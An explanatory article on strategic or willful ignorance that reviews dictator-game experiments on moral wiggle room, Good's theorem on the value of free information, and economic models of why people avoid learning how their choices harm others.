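# Strategic ignorance: avoiding information about how one's choices affect others, in people and in AI agents

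## What happens when people can choose not to know how their choice affects someone else?

Strategic ignorance means declining available information because having it would make a preferred action harder to take or to justify. Much of the literature calls it "willful ignorance". Everyday examples are easy to find. *Behavioral Biases in Information Acquisition* (Feiler 2007) mentions people who let the phone ring in case a charity is calling. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, by the political theorist Spiekermann (2013), describes a frequent flyer who likes to hear how efficient aircraft are becoming but avoids the emissions figures for his own flights. Such examples are hard to prove, because an onlooker cannot tell whether the person by the phone is just busy or whether the flyer ever thought of checking. Economists and psychologists have therefore studied the behaviour mainly in the laboratory,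 where an experimenter can offer people a fact for free, one click away, and count how many decline it. The question now extends to AI agents, since many of them decide what to look up before they act.

### The experiment of Dana, Weber and Kuang

Much of this laboratory work builds on an experiment in Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, which was published online in 2006 but is mostly cited by its 2007 print date. The experiment uses the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money they and a passive recipient each receive. The recipient cannot refuse the money or retaliate. The pair play once, and neither learns the other's identity. Someone who cared only about money would keep as much as the rules allow. But according to Feiler's summary of the literature, dictators who can divide a sum as they like give away about 20 to 30 percent of it. Economists had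 explained this by assuming that people enjoy giving or dislike unequal outcomes. Dana, Weber and Kuang wanted to know whether the generosity showed any concern for what the recipient ends up with.

They cut the game down to two options, A and B. In the full-information treatment (a treatment is one version of an experiment, which one group of participants goes through) every dictator saw this table from the start:

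| Conflict state | Dictator receives | Recipient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 |

The "conflict state" is so named because the option that pays the dictator more pays the recipient less. The dictator can raise the recipient's pay by four dollars by giving up one.

A separate group of people went through the hidden-information treatment. Their instructions explained that A would pay the dictator $6 and B would pay $5, whatever happened, and that the recipient's pay would follow either the table above or the one below, with equal probability:

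| Aligned state | Dictator receives | Recipient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $1 |

Here A is better for both of them. Before choosing A or B, the dictator could see their own two payoffs but not the recipient's. The dictator could click a button for free to find out which table applied, or choose without clicking it.

For a dictator who has not clicked, options A and B each give the recipient $1 or $5 with equal chances, an average of $3. The dictator therefore cannot favour the recipient by choosing one over the other, and A pays the dictator a dollar more, so taking A is sensible. But a dictator who wants the recipient to have $5 can always arrange it by clicking and then choosing B in the conflict state or A in the aligned state. The moral decision, if there is one, is therefore whether to click. Dana, Weber and Kuang used the term "moral wiggle room"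 for features of a situation, such as uncertainty about consequences, that let a person act selfishly without openly breaking a moral standard.

### What the dictators chose

With full information, 14 of 19 dictators (74%) chose B. In the hidden-information treatment, 14 of 32 (44%) never looked, a share researchers call the ignorance rate. Of the 16 dictators in that treatment who were in the conflict state, only 6 (37%) chose B. This is half the share under full information, although any of the 16 could have gotten full information with one click.

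| Treatment and state | Recipient's payoffs | Dictators | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, conflict state | Shown from the start | 19 | 5 (26%) | 14 (74%) |
| Hidden information, conflict state | Revealed | 8 | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) |
| Hidden information, conflict state | Left hidden | 8 | 8 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hidden information, aligned state | Revealed | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1 (10%) |
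| Hidden information, aligned state | Left hidden | 6 | 4 (67%) | 2 (33%) |

Feiler gives the counts for full information and for the conflict state. The counts for the aligned state follow from the overall ignorance rate and the percentages that Larson and Capra (2009) reprint in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

In the conflict state, the whole fall in generosity comes from the eight people who did not look, all of whom took the extra dollar. Of the eight who looked, six gave it up, almost the same proportion as among the fully informed. In the aligned state, nine of the ten who looked took A. The tenth gave up a dollar and left the recipient four dollars worse off. That may have been spite, but a mistake seems more likely, and a few of these choices are probably noise.

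Spiekermann reports the same result as 86% of ignorant dictators choosing A. This figure pools the two states, with eight of eight dictators choosing A in the conflict state and four of six in the aligned state, for a total of 12 of 14. The difference between 100% and 67% cannot be an effect of the state, because these dictators did not know which state they were in. Two of them chose B, and by chance both were in the aligned state, where their sacrifice harmed the person it was presumably meant to help. The pooled 86% is therefore a better estimate of what people do when they have not looked than the 100%, which covers only the eight dictators in the conflict state.

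If chance had put those two blind choices of B in the conflict state, in place of two choices of A, the share choosing B there would have been 8 of 16 rather than 6 of 16, a noticeably smaller drop from 74%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04 for the difference between the actual shares, 14 of 19 and 6 of 16. The 95% confidence interval for the ignorance rate runs from roughly 28% to 61%. The experiment is good evidence that a substantial minority of people will choose not to see such information, but pooled estimates from later studies are a far better guide to the size of that minority.

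Feiler also objected that different people took part in the two treatments. With groups this small, the full-information group may by chance have contained more people who care about equality. The design also can't show which of the ignorant dictators would have chosen B had they seen the table. She therefore had the same 54 Caltech undergraduates face both situations, among other variants, with the same numbers in the payoff tables. When they knew they were in the conflict state, 22 of the 54 (41%) chose A. When the two states were equally likely and the table was hidden, 20 of the 54 (37%) left it hidden, and 12 of the 25 who were in fact in the conflict state (48%) chose A.

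Selfish choices thus rose by seven percentage points, compared with 37 points (from 26% to 63%) in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment. Feiler did not find a significant difference between the two sets of results, and her experiment differed from theirs in ways that could have affected the comparison. Each of her participants was both a dictator and a recipient, which she thought might make them slightly more generous. Her payoffs were in an experimental currency worth 15 units to the dollar, so choosing B cost about seven cents. Still, her figures suggest that people do avoid the information, and that this may harm recipients less than the original experiment implies.

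### Two other excuses, and an "illusory" preference

Ignorance was one of three kinds of wiggle room that Dana and colleagues tested. In another treatment, two dictators shared responsibility for the outcome. According to *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016), both dictators received $6 and the recipient $1 only if both dictators chose the selfish option; otherwise all three received $5. Either dictator could therefore guarantee the equal split, so someone who wanted that outcome had no reason to behave differently from a lone dictator. Yet more dictators chose selfishly than when they decided alone. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrates the logic with ice cream. If Bob and Alice each pick vanilla when choosing alone, but pick chocolate when they get it only if both ask for it, they probably wanted chocolate all along and disliked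 being the one to blame.

The remaining treatment offered plausible deniability. A timer could cut the dictator off after about four seconds, in which case the computer picked the equal or the unequal split at random. The recipient could not tell whether a person or the machine had decided. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that the timer cut off 7 of 29 dictators, although they had had enough time to choose. Of the 22 who made their own choice, 12 (55%) took the unequal split. In all, 59% of the outcomes were unequal, against 26% in the full-information treatment. Chance raised the 59% slightly, since it implies that the computer picked the unequal split in five of its seven random draws.

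From the three treatments, Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair under full information "mainly because they intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others". Their subtitle refers to "an illusory preference for fairness", but "illusory" is a strong word for these data. Six of the 16 dictators in the conflict state could have stayed ignorant but looked anyway and gave up the dollar, so the preference is at most illusory in part, or in some people. Spiekermann raises a different doubt, drawing on his work with Arne Weiss. Some participants may sincerely believe that fairness demands a sacrifice when the harm is certain and demands less when it is not. They would then have a real attachment to a lenient norm.

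It is also unclear how much these excuses matter outside the dictator game, where the recipient is a stranger who has done nothing for the dictator. Van der Weele and colleagues added the timer to a trust game, in which a first player can send money to a second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides whether to return a share. The timer made no detectable difference to how many people returned money, and it cut off only 2 of 256 decisions across this game and a companion game about punishment. Regner used payoffs closer to the original ones and found the opposite. Only 1 of 16 trusted players chose selfishly when no excuse was available, compared with 8 of the 20 who chose before the timer cut them off and 9 of the 20 who shared responsibility with another player. Neither experiment let anyone remain ignorant, so the disagreement affects the broad claim about illusory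 fairness but not the hidden-information result.

### Larson and Capra's replication

A more mundane objection to that result is that the dictators may have stayed ignorant because they didn't bother to click the button, not because they wanted to avoid the information. Larson and Capra set out three versions of this objection. The first is that clicking takes a little effort. The second is that it delays the dictator's payment, because someone who clicks must wait to learn the recipient's payoffs before choosing. The third, which they took most seriously, is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Dictators in the original design stayed ignorant by doing nothing, and people might be much less willing to be ignorant if they had to act to become so.

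So Larson and Capra ran the experiment without computers. They recruited 54 students at Emory University, half of them dictators, and kept the original payoffs. In the hidden-information treatment, each dictator went alone to a desk with two folders, one labelled as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them, and could open only one. The first contained the actual payoff table, which a coin flip had determined before the session. The other contained a table with question marks in place of the recipient's payoffs. Both choices required an action, and both took the same effort and time. The procedure was also double-blind, so neither the recipients nor the experimenters could find out what any particular dictator had done. Dictators took their own pay from an envelope and dropped the recipient's share in a box.

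The results were similar to the earlier ones. With full information, 78% of dictators chose B, compared with 22% in the conflict state with hidden information. In the hidden-information treatment, 53% of dictators opened the folder that told them nothing, and all of them chose A. While the dictators were deciding, the recipients wrote down why they thought someone might open that folder. One suggested that it was "to remain blind to what they are doing to the other person". This is a recipient's guess, so it is weak evidence of a dictator's motive, but it shows that at least some participants understood what the folders were for.

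The study was small. Its percentages match 7 of 9 dictators choosing B with full information and 2 of 9 choosing it in the conflict state with hidden information. Larson and Capra report a p-value of 0.028 for that difference, which matches a one-sided test on those counts. A two-sided test gives about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result would be weak evidence on its own, and it matters mostly because it agrees with the earlier experiment.

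The results differed from the original experiment in one respect. Of the dictators who looked and found themselves in the conflict state, 60% chose the selfish option, A, compared with 25% in the original. If hidden information reduces generosity only by letting people avoid knowing, those who choose to know should be about as generous as anyone with full information, but these dictators were less generous. Larson and Capra suggest that they had found a second excuse. The recipient could not be sure that the dictator had looked, so an informed dictator could take the money and still pass for an ignorant one. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the 60% appears to be three people out of five, and the difference from the original experiment is not statistically significant. If one of those three had chosen differently, most of the five would have been generous.

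The folders address two of the three worries, effort and delay, better than the third, omission. The informative folder was on the same desk and took no longer to open, and about half of the dictators left it shut. Larson and Capra concede in a footnote that people may still think of opening the "do not reveal" folder as a kind of omission, because it amounts to declining to find something out.

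## Why is it puzzling that anyone turns down free information?

Some dictators left the button alone even though pressing it was free. This is puzzling because, on the standard economic view, someone might be indifferent to free information but should never prefer to be without it. As *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) summarises this view, information is valuable only so far as it leads to better decisions, and a person who has no use for it can ignore it without being worse off. The conclusion follows mathematically from a few assumptions about how people decide, so if people do prefer ignorance, at least one of those assumptions must be false of them.

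### Good's theorem

The best-known proof is in a short paper by the statistician I. J. Good, "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of it in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds a version in L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

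The theorem concerns an agent who must choose one of several acts without knowing which state the world is in. The agent assigns each state a probability and each outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The agent can choose now, or first make a free observation, revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence), and then choose. Good proved that the expected utility of looking first is at least as high as that of choosing now, and strictly higher if there is any chance that the observation will change the choice.

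The proof works because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Suppose A is the best act without looking. An agent who looks can still take A whatever it sees, and will then do exactly as well on average as if it had not looked. It has reason to switch from A only when the observation makes another act better, and each such switch raises its expected utility.

To put this in symbols, let *g(k, j)* be the probability of observation *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that observation. An agent who chooses now must add up these numbers for each act and take the act with the largest total. An agent who looks first can take the largest number for each observation and add those up:

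Σₖ maxⱼ *g(k, j)* ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g(k, j)*

Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximise total income after tax can do at least as well by giving each state the tax regime that suits it best as by imposing one regime on the whole country.

The result holds only on average, so a true observation can still mislead, as when a usually reliable tipster is wrong about a horse. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that makes a proposition more or less likely without settling it for certain. Skyrms extended it further, to any change of belief that the agent regards in advance as learning, even one that comes from thinking alone.

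Good compared having some information with having none. The statistician David Blackwell had already studied when one source of information is better than another for everyone, whatever they have to decide. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he built on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person with the first can match any expected losses achievable with the second. He proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the first experiment's results could generate the second's. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states but left the general case open. The converse does hold in general, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the two conditions as equivalent.

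The two folders in Larson and Capra's replication are a simple example. Anyone could turn the informative folder into the uninformative one by covering up the recipient's payoffs, so a dictator who cares only about the payments cannot do better with the uninformative folder, whatever they want the recipient to get.

### What looking is worth in the 2007 game

Suppose that a dictator's utility is their own pay plus *w* times the recipient's pay. The weight *w* measures how much the dictator cares about the recipient: with *w* = 0.5, the dictator would give up as much as fifty cents for the recipient to have another dollar. Here are the utilities in Dana, Weber and Kuang's game for a dictator who cares a little and one who cares more:

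| | Conflict state | Aligned state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.1, option A | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| *w* = 0.1, option B | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| *w* = 0.1, best option after looking | 6.1 (A) | 6.5 (A) | 6.3 |
| *w* = 0.5, option A | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| *w* = 0.5, option B | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| *w* = 0.5, best option after looking | 7.5 (B) | 8.5 (A) | 8.0 |

The dictator with *w* = 0.1 takes A in both states, so they gain nothing by looking. The dictator with *w* = 0.5 switches to B if they look and find the conflict state, which raises their average utility from 7.5 to 8.0. They should therefore be willing to pay up to fifty cents to look.

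The general formula takes only a few steps. Without looking, A yields 6 + 3*w* on average and B yields 5 + 3*w*, so A is better for every value of *w*. (Two of the 14 ignorant dictators chose B anyway, which no value of *w* can explain.) After looking, A is still better in the aligned state for anyone who wishes the recipient well. In the conflict state A yields 6 + *w* and B yields 5 + 5*w*, so B is better if *w* exceeds 0.25. A dictator with such a *w* who looks can expect half of 5 + 5*w* plus half of 6 + 5*w*, which comes to 5.5 + 5*w*. Subtracting the 6 + 3*w* available without looking leaves 2*w* − 0.5. Hence:

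value of looking = the larger of 0 and 2*w* − 0.5

This is never negative. Even a dictator spiteful enough to give up a dollar to make the recipient worse off (*w* below −0.25) would want to look, because they need to know when B will do that.

A less reliable button would be worth less, as Blackwell's ordering implies. One that showed the right table nine times in ten would be worth thirty cents to the dictator with *w* = 0.5. One that was right only three times in four would be worth nothing to that dictator, because acting on it would do no better on average than always taking A.

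### How much of the ignorance breaks the rule

Spiekermann writes that a dictator who cares only about how payoffs are distributed would always reveal the information, which is slightly too strong, because a dictator with a *w* below 0.25 gains nothing by revealing it and may as well not. Some ignorance is therefore compatible with the theorem, and the full-information treatment gives a rough idea of how much.

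In that treatment, 5 of 19 dictators (26%) took the extra dollar, so at most 26% appear selfish, meaning that the information would be worth nothing to them. If the hidden-information group had the same mix of people, and every selfish dictator in it chose not to click, 26% would have stayed ignorant. Instead, 14 of 32 (44%) did. At least 17 percentage points of the ignorance (calculated before rounding) would then come from people this utility function cannot describe.

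The bound does not depend on the exact form of the function. Suppose someone prefers $5 each to $6 for themselves and $1 for the recipient, and also prefers the option that is better for both in the aligned state. They want different options in the two states, so they gain by finding out which state they are in. This holds whether they dislike inequality or just value the recipient's pay.

The real excess may be larger, because some selfish dictators did look. Two of the 16 in the conflict state looked and took the dollar anyway. They may just have been curious. Golman and colleagues cite an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which participants paid to learn which state they were in even though the same choice was best in every state. If about 12% of the group were selfish people who looked, only about 14% were selfish people who didn't, which leaves 30 points of the ignorance unexplained,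 though this estimate rests on two people.

A more basic problem with both figures is that they compare two small, separate groups. The difference between 5 of 19 and 14 of 32 is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.25), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 44 percentage points. The dictators' final choices are better evidence. If everyone with a *w* above 0.25 had clicked, the share choosing B in the conflict state would have been about the same in both treatments, but it fell from 74% to 37%.

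Other experiments give mixed support. In Larson and Capra's replication, the corresponding gap was 31 points (53% ignorant against 22% selfish), but their groups were even smaller. Feiler, who had no separate groups to compare, found no such gap (37% against 41%), so selfish people could account for all of the ignorance in those totals. It seems likely that some people who would have chosen B avoid finding out that they should, but we can't tell how many from these three experiments.

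### What the theorem takes for granted

For the people who do break the rule, the proof narrows down the possible explanations. It relies on four assumptions that could plausibly fail in the dictator game:

1. The agent cares only about outcomes, which here are the two payments, and not about its own beliefs or feelings.
2. Looking costs nothing, and neither does thinking about what one sees.
3. Looking does not change what the acts lead to, for example by changing how other people react.
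4. The agent expects to update its beliefs correctly and then to choose by the preferences it has now.

People often care about their beliefs for reasons other than how useful they are. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, who offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. To avoid learning their result, 5% gave up $10 for the first virus and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. Laziness cannot explain this, since these people paid to stay ignorant. The review also describes evidence that investors log in to their retirement accounts less often when the market has fallen. A dictator may similarly find it unpleasant to know that an extra dollar for them costs someone else four. If so, taking the dollar feels different when they don't know this, even though the payments are the same.

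The trouble of looking is a less interesting explanation, but the formula shows that even a little trouble could matter. A dictator with *w* = 0.3 gains only ten cents on average by looking, and one with *w* = 0.26 gains two. At the much lower stakes of Feiler's experiment, even a participant with *w* = 0.5 would have gained just over three cents, and the trouble of clicking might outweigh that. To exclude such cases, Golman and colleagues count information avoidance as "active" only if the person knows that the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. Larson and Capra made the effort and delay equal for both folders, but looking could still take more thought, because a dictator who sees the conflict table has to weigh one dollar against four.

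Looking can also change the situation. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry. When they need it, he assures Abbott that it is dry because he has already lit it to check. More often the change comes through other people. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who avoids asking members whether they would accept management's first offer, since not knowing makes it easier to hold out for a better one. This kind of strategy requires an audience that can tell whether one has looked. The dictators chose in private whether to look, and Larson and Capra's version was also double-blind. An audience is therefore not a promising explanation of the basic result, unless dictators are their own audience.

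People may also distrust their future selves. Skyrms shows why the theorem depends on this trust by imagining a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst available act. Such a person would be right to avoid evidence. A more ordinary case is a diner who wants cake. In a study by Woolley and Risen that Golman and colleagues describe, 63% of participants who imagined being offered a slice did not want to know how many calories it had. The researchers then told everyone a number anyway. High numbers put people off the cake whether or not they had wanted the information, which suggests that it could change the choices of those who had declined it. The choice was hypothetical, so this is only modest evidence about real choices. But a dictator could reason in the same way: "I want the six dollars, and if I see the wrong table I will feel that I have to give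 one up."

Golman and colleagues classify moral wiggle room as this kind of conflict within a person. They discuss plausible deniability under the same heading, but add that it can also protect someone from blame or punishment by others, so it would fit equally well among the strategies aimed at other people.

Philosophers have found further exceptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". One counterexample, due to Ahmed and Salow, involves an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. You can bet that the hand is on an odd number or that it is on an even number, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. A glance narrows the position down to the true one and its two neighbours, but is too imprecise to show you exactly which three positions remain. Two of the three are on the losing side, so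 the glance leads you to buy the losing bet. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that this account of what a glance teaches is controversial. The problem does not arise for the dictators, who would have seen the exact payoffs.

The other exception is closer to the dictators' situation. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Some decision theorists hold that you should treat your own choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. Skyrms points out that a person who decides this way would refuse a free peek inside, because after peeking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. A dictator's choice can be evidence about what kind of person the dictator is, though not about which payoff table applies,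 since chance has already settled that. Someone who cares what kind of person they are may therefore have a reason not to look.

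## What could make ignorance worth choosing?

Good's theorem applies to people who care only about outcomes. Most explanations of why a dictator would refuse free information suppose that dictators also care about what they know when they choose, or about what the choice shows about them. A simpler possibility is that many ignorant dictators had no motive for staying ignorant and just weren't paying attention.

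### Morality as a constraint

Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, modelled chosen ignorance more than a decade before Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment. The paper contrasts two ways of being moral. A person with moral preferences wants other people to do well, much as they want their food to taste good. A person under a moral constraint wants what is good for themselves, but accepts a rule about what they may do to get it. "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints," Rabin wrote. Shoppers are keen to know whether food will taste good, but may be less keen to know whether producing it harmed anyone, because the answer could stop them from buying it.

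In his model, a person can do something that gives them pleasure worth *v*, a number between 0 and 1, but that may do others harm worth 1. They believe the probability of harm is *q*. The person with moral preferences subtracts the expected harm from the pleasure, so they go ahead if *q* is no greater than *v*. The rule-follower goes ahead whenever *q* is at or below some limit, but not above it, and enjoys the full pleasure. If that limit equals *v*, the two behave identically for any given belief.

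The person with moral preferences and the rule-follower behave differently once they can choose what to learn. Suppose the pleasure is worth 0.4 and the chance of harm is 30%, so both would go ahead based on what they already know. If information is free, the person with moral preferences finds out first and goes ahead only in the 70% of cases where there is no harm. The rule-follower is already permitted to go ahead, and more evidence could only remove that permission, so they learn nothing that would change their choice and do harm 30% of the time.

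If the chance of harm is instead 70%, the rule-follower is not allowed to go ahead, so they now seek the kind of evidence they avoided when they had permission. Rabin lets them choose any source, however partial, as long as it is honest, meaning that their beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the original 70%. Half the time, the best source for their purposes lowers the probability to exactly 40%, which is just low enough for them to go ahead. The rest of the time, it shows that harm is certain. They therefore go ahead half the time and do harm in 20% of all cases.

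Rabin proved that the rule-follower is always at least as likely to do harm as the matching person with moral preferences, however hard the information is to get. He concluded that there is no point in forcing easily obtained information on people with moral preferences who have ignored it, because they would have looked if it could have changed their minds. Forcing it on rule-followers may change what they do, so a warning that shoppers cannot miss may work where a leaflet on request does not. Encouraging people to think for themselves can make them behave worse, because it gives them more ways to conclude that an act is permitted. Rabin also suspected that laboratory experiments with obvious trade-offs exaggerate how moral people are in more ambiguous situations, and Dana and colleagues' results fit that suspicion well.

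### A negative value of information

A small change to the dictator's utility function expresses the same idea in the 2007 game. As before, the dictator values their own pay plus *w* times the recipient's pay. We now subtract *c* if the dictator takes option A knowing that it hurts the recipient, but not if they take A in ignorance. We can think of *c* as guilt, measured in dollars.

Without looking, A still yields 6 + 3*w* on average. In the aligned state A hurts nobody, so a dictator who looks and finds that state still gets 6 + 5*w* from it. In the conflict state A now yields only 6 + *w* − *c*, while B yields 5 + 5*w*, so the dictator picks B if *c* + 4*w* exceeds 1. A dictator who would do so can expect 5.5 + 5*w* from looking. Subtracting the 6 + 3*w* available without looking gives

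value of looking = 2*w* − 0.5

Without guilt, this expression applied only to dictators with *w* above 0.25, and looking was worth zero to the rest. Guilt makes some of the others switch to B when informed, and for them the expression is negative. With *w* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, it is −0.3. This dictator chooses B when informed, because B is worth 5.5 to them and A only 5.1, but they would pay up to thirty cents to stay uninformed.

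A dictator with less guilt may look, take A anyway and feel bad about it. This happens in half of all cases, so looking is worth −*c*/2 to them. In general, the value of looking is the larger of −*c*/2 and 2*w* − 0.5. Here are four dictators:

| Dictator | Choice after seeing the conflict table | Average without looking | Average after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.1, *c* = 0 | A | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
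| *w* = 0.1, *c* = 0.2 | A | 6.3 | 6.2 | −0.1 |
| *w* = 0.1, *c* = 1 | B | 6.3 | 6.0 | −0.3 |
| *w* = 0.5, *c* = 1 | B | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

Anyone with *w* above 0.25 wants to look, however prone to guilt they are. The people who avoid looking care little about the recipient's pay but dislike hurting someone knowingly. Rabin's rule-follower is the extreme case, with *w* = 0 and *c* of at least 1. Looking costs such a person fifty cents on average, the most it can cost anyone who does not wish the recipient ill.

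The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that taking A in ignorance causes no guilt. Suppose a dictator also feels guilt, worth *d* dollars, about taking A after declining to look. The value of looking rises by *d*, so for the dictator with *w* = 0.1 and *c* = 1 it becomes *d* − 0.3. This dictator will look if *d* is more than thirty cents.

Rabin saw this problem and showed that a person whose moral rule also requires them to inquire properly will behave just like someone with moral preferences. His results therefore hold only if people are unaware that they are steering their own beliefs, or don't mind doing so. He preferred the first explanation because he found it implausible that someone would explicitly think that they need only turn over a sheet of paper to learn the consequences, but will leave it alone so as to feel justified. Yet the dictators were in almost exactly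 this situation, with a button in place of the paper. If they were avoiding the information on purpose, refusing to look must have made them feel much less guilty than knowingly taking the money would have.

### What a choice shows about the person who makes it

In *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, Grossman and van der Weele (2013) try to explain how ignorance can serve as an excuse for someone who knows they chose it. Their explanation is self-signalling, in which people learn what kind of person they are from their own choices, so they choose partly for what the choice would show about them. The work was later published as *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017).

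Bénabou and Henkel's review of the economics of identity distinguishes theories that treat identity as a matter of preferences from those that treat it as a matter of beliefs about oneself. Self-signalling is of the second kind. Grossman and van der Weele's self-signalling model, adapted from one that Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published in 2006, divides a person into two parts. One part knows how much the person cares about others and makes the choices. The other doesn't know this and has to infer it from what the person did and what they knew. It is natural to think of this second part as a later self who no longer remembers why they acted as they did.

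Each person in the model has a type, θ, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much they care about others, like *w* in the dictator game. They can help others at a cost to themselves, without being sure that the help will do any good. Three things enter their utility:

- if they help, the benefit to others multiplied by θ, minus the cost of helping;
- the price of finding out whether help would do good, if there is one;
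- the θ that their observing self would infer from their behaviour, multiplied by a number for how much they care about their self-image.

A minority of people are wholly selfish, with a θ of zero and no interest in their self-image. Everyone else cares about their self-image, but not enough to help others for that reason alone.

Grossman and van der Weele look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which everyone does what is best for them given what observers infer, and those inferences are correct on average. In the one they focus on, people with a θ below some threshold neither look nor help, while people above it look, and help if it would do good. Anyone who looks, learns that help would do good and refuses must therefore be wholly selfish, because everyone else who looks would help. But a person who doesn't look could be anyone below the threshold, so the observing self assigns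 them the average θ of that group, which is unflattering but higher than the zero assigned to someone who looks and refuses.

Some illustrative numbers show how this can make ignorance attractive. Suppose that helping costs 1, that it brings others a benefit of 2 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, and that anyone can find out for free which it will be. Let θ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with only a handful of wholly selfish people, and let self-image have a weight of 0.9. The threshold then comes out at 0.25. The observing self infers an average θ of 0.125 for those who don't look, 0.625 for those who look and do the right thing, and 0 for those who knowingly refuse. Ann has a θ of 0.24, just below the threshold. These are her options:

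| What Ann does | Utility if help would do good (90%) | Utility if it would not (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look, doesn't help | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Looks, helps if it would do good | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Looks, doesn't help either way | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

If Ann looked and found that help would do good, she would help, because 0.04 is better than seeing herself as wholly selfish. But she does best by not looking, and would pay a little to avoid looking. She resembles the dictator with *w* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, but that example assumed that ignorance feels less bad than knowing selfishness. In Ann's case, the difference comes from what each choice would reveal about her.

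Grossman and van der Weele point out that an ignorant person like Ann can credibly tell herself that she would have helped if she had known. Among the people who don't look in this example, only those with a θ between about 0.22 and 0.25 would have helped. The others, who are the majority, would have refused even if they had known, and they benefit from being hard to tell apart from Ann.

One condition of the argument is that help must be likely enough to do good. If help were often useless, selfish people would be tempted to find out, hoping for an excuse to keep their money and still look like someone who cares. Whether the even odds of the 2007 game are high enough depends on how altruism is distributed and on how many wholly selfish people choose to find out. The model also has another equilibrium, in which the observing self takes ignorance as a very bad sign and people who care about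 their image avoid it if information is easy to get. Grossman and van der Weele regard it as an empirical question which equilibrium, if either, people are in. Their theory therefore shows only that ignorance can protect a person's self-image.

More dictators stayed ignorant in 2007 than were selfish under full information, and explaining this takes a further step. In the full-information treatment, every wholly selfish dictator takes the extra dollar. This makes taking it look bad, so some only slightly altruistic people share to avoid seeming wholly selfish. When the information is hidden but free, some wholly selfish people will, out of curiosity, click the button to reveal it. Clicking then becomes weaker evidence of good character, and the slightly altruistic have less reason to do it. Grossman and van der Weele prove that ignorance can exceed selfishness for this reason if there are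 enough wholly selfish people (though not too many), enough of them are curious, and people care enough about their self-image. Ann's world has too few wholly selfish people for this: 25% stay ignorant, but 27.5% would be selfish under full information.

Suppose that dictators must first say what they would do in each state, and can find out only afterwards which state they are in. Self-signalling theory predicts that curious dictators will look, because their answers have already shown what kind of person they are and ignorance can no longer hide it. A theory in which people care only about outcomes predicts less looking than when the information comes before the choice, because it now arrives too late to be useful. This test would not separate self-signalling from a moral constraint, however, because a dictator who has written "A, even if it hurts the recipient" has already broken a rule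 against knowingly causing harm.

### Norms that say little about uncertain harm

Both theories so far treat ignorance as a way to escape a rule or an unflattering conclusion. In *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, Spiekermann and Weiss (2016) offer an explanation in which the ignorant dictator may have nothing to escape. Among people who comply with norms, they distinguish objective compliers, for whom the right action depends on the facts, from subjective compliers, for whom it depends on what they believe the facts to be. Objective compliers want as much information as they can get, because without it they may do the wrong thing. Subjective compliers acquire information only if they expect it, on average, to reduce what the norm requires of them.

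On this account, moral wiggle room exists because norms are coarse. Suppose a finely graded norm required half the sacrifice when harm was half as likely. A subjective complier could not reduce what they owed on average by staying ignorant, because if they looked, they would owe the full sacrifice half the time and nothing the other half. But ordinary norms seldom work like this. "Don't take a dollar if it costs someone else four" is clear enough when the cost is certain, but gives little guidance when the chance is even. Someone who thinks it requires nothing in that case owes nothing while the table is hidden, but would owe a dollar half the time if they looked.

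In the hidden-information treatment, the subjective complier behaves like Rabin's rule-follower, and for much the same reason. Both also look for evidence when the norm already demands a sacrifice and the facts might release them from it. Unlike Rabin, Spiekermann and Weiss deny that the ignorance has to involve manipulating beliefs. If Spiekermann and Weiss are right, convincing subjective compliers that fairness requires people to check could get them to look.

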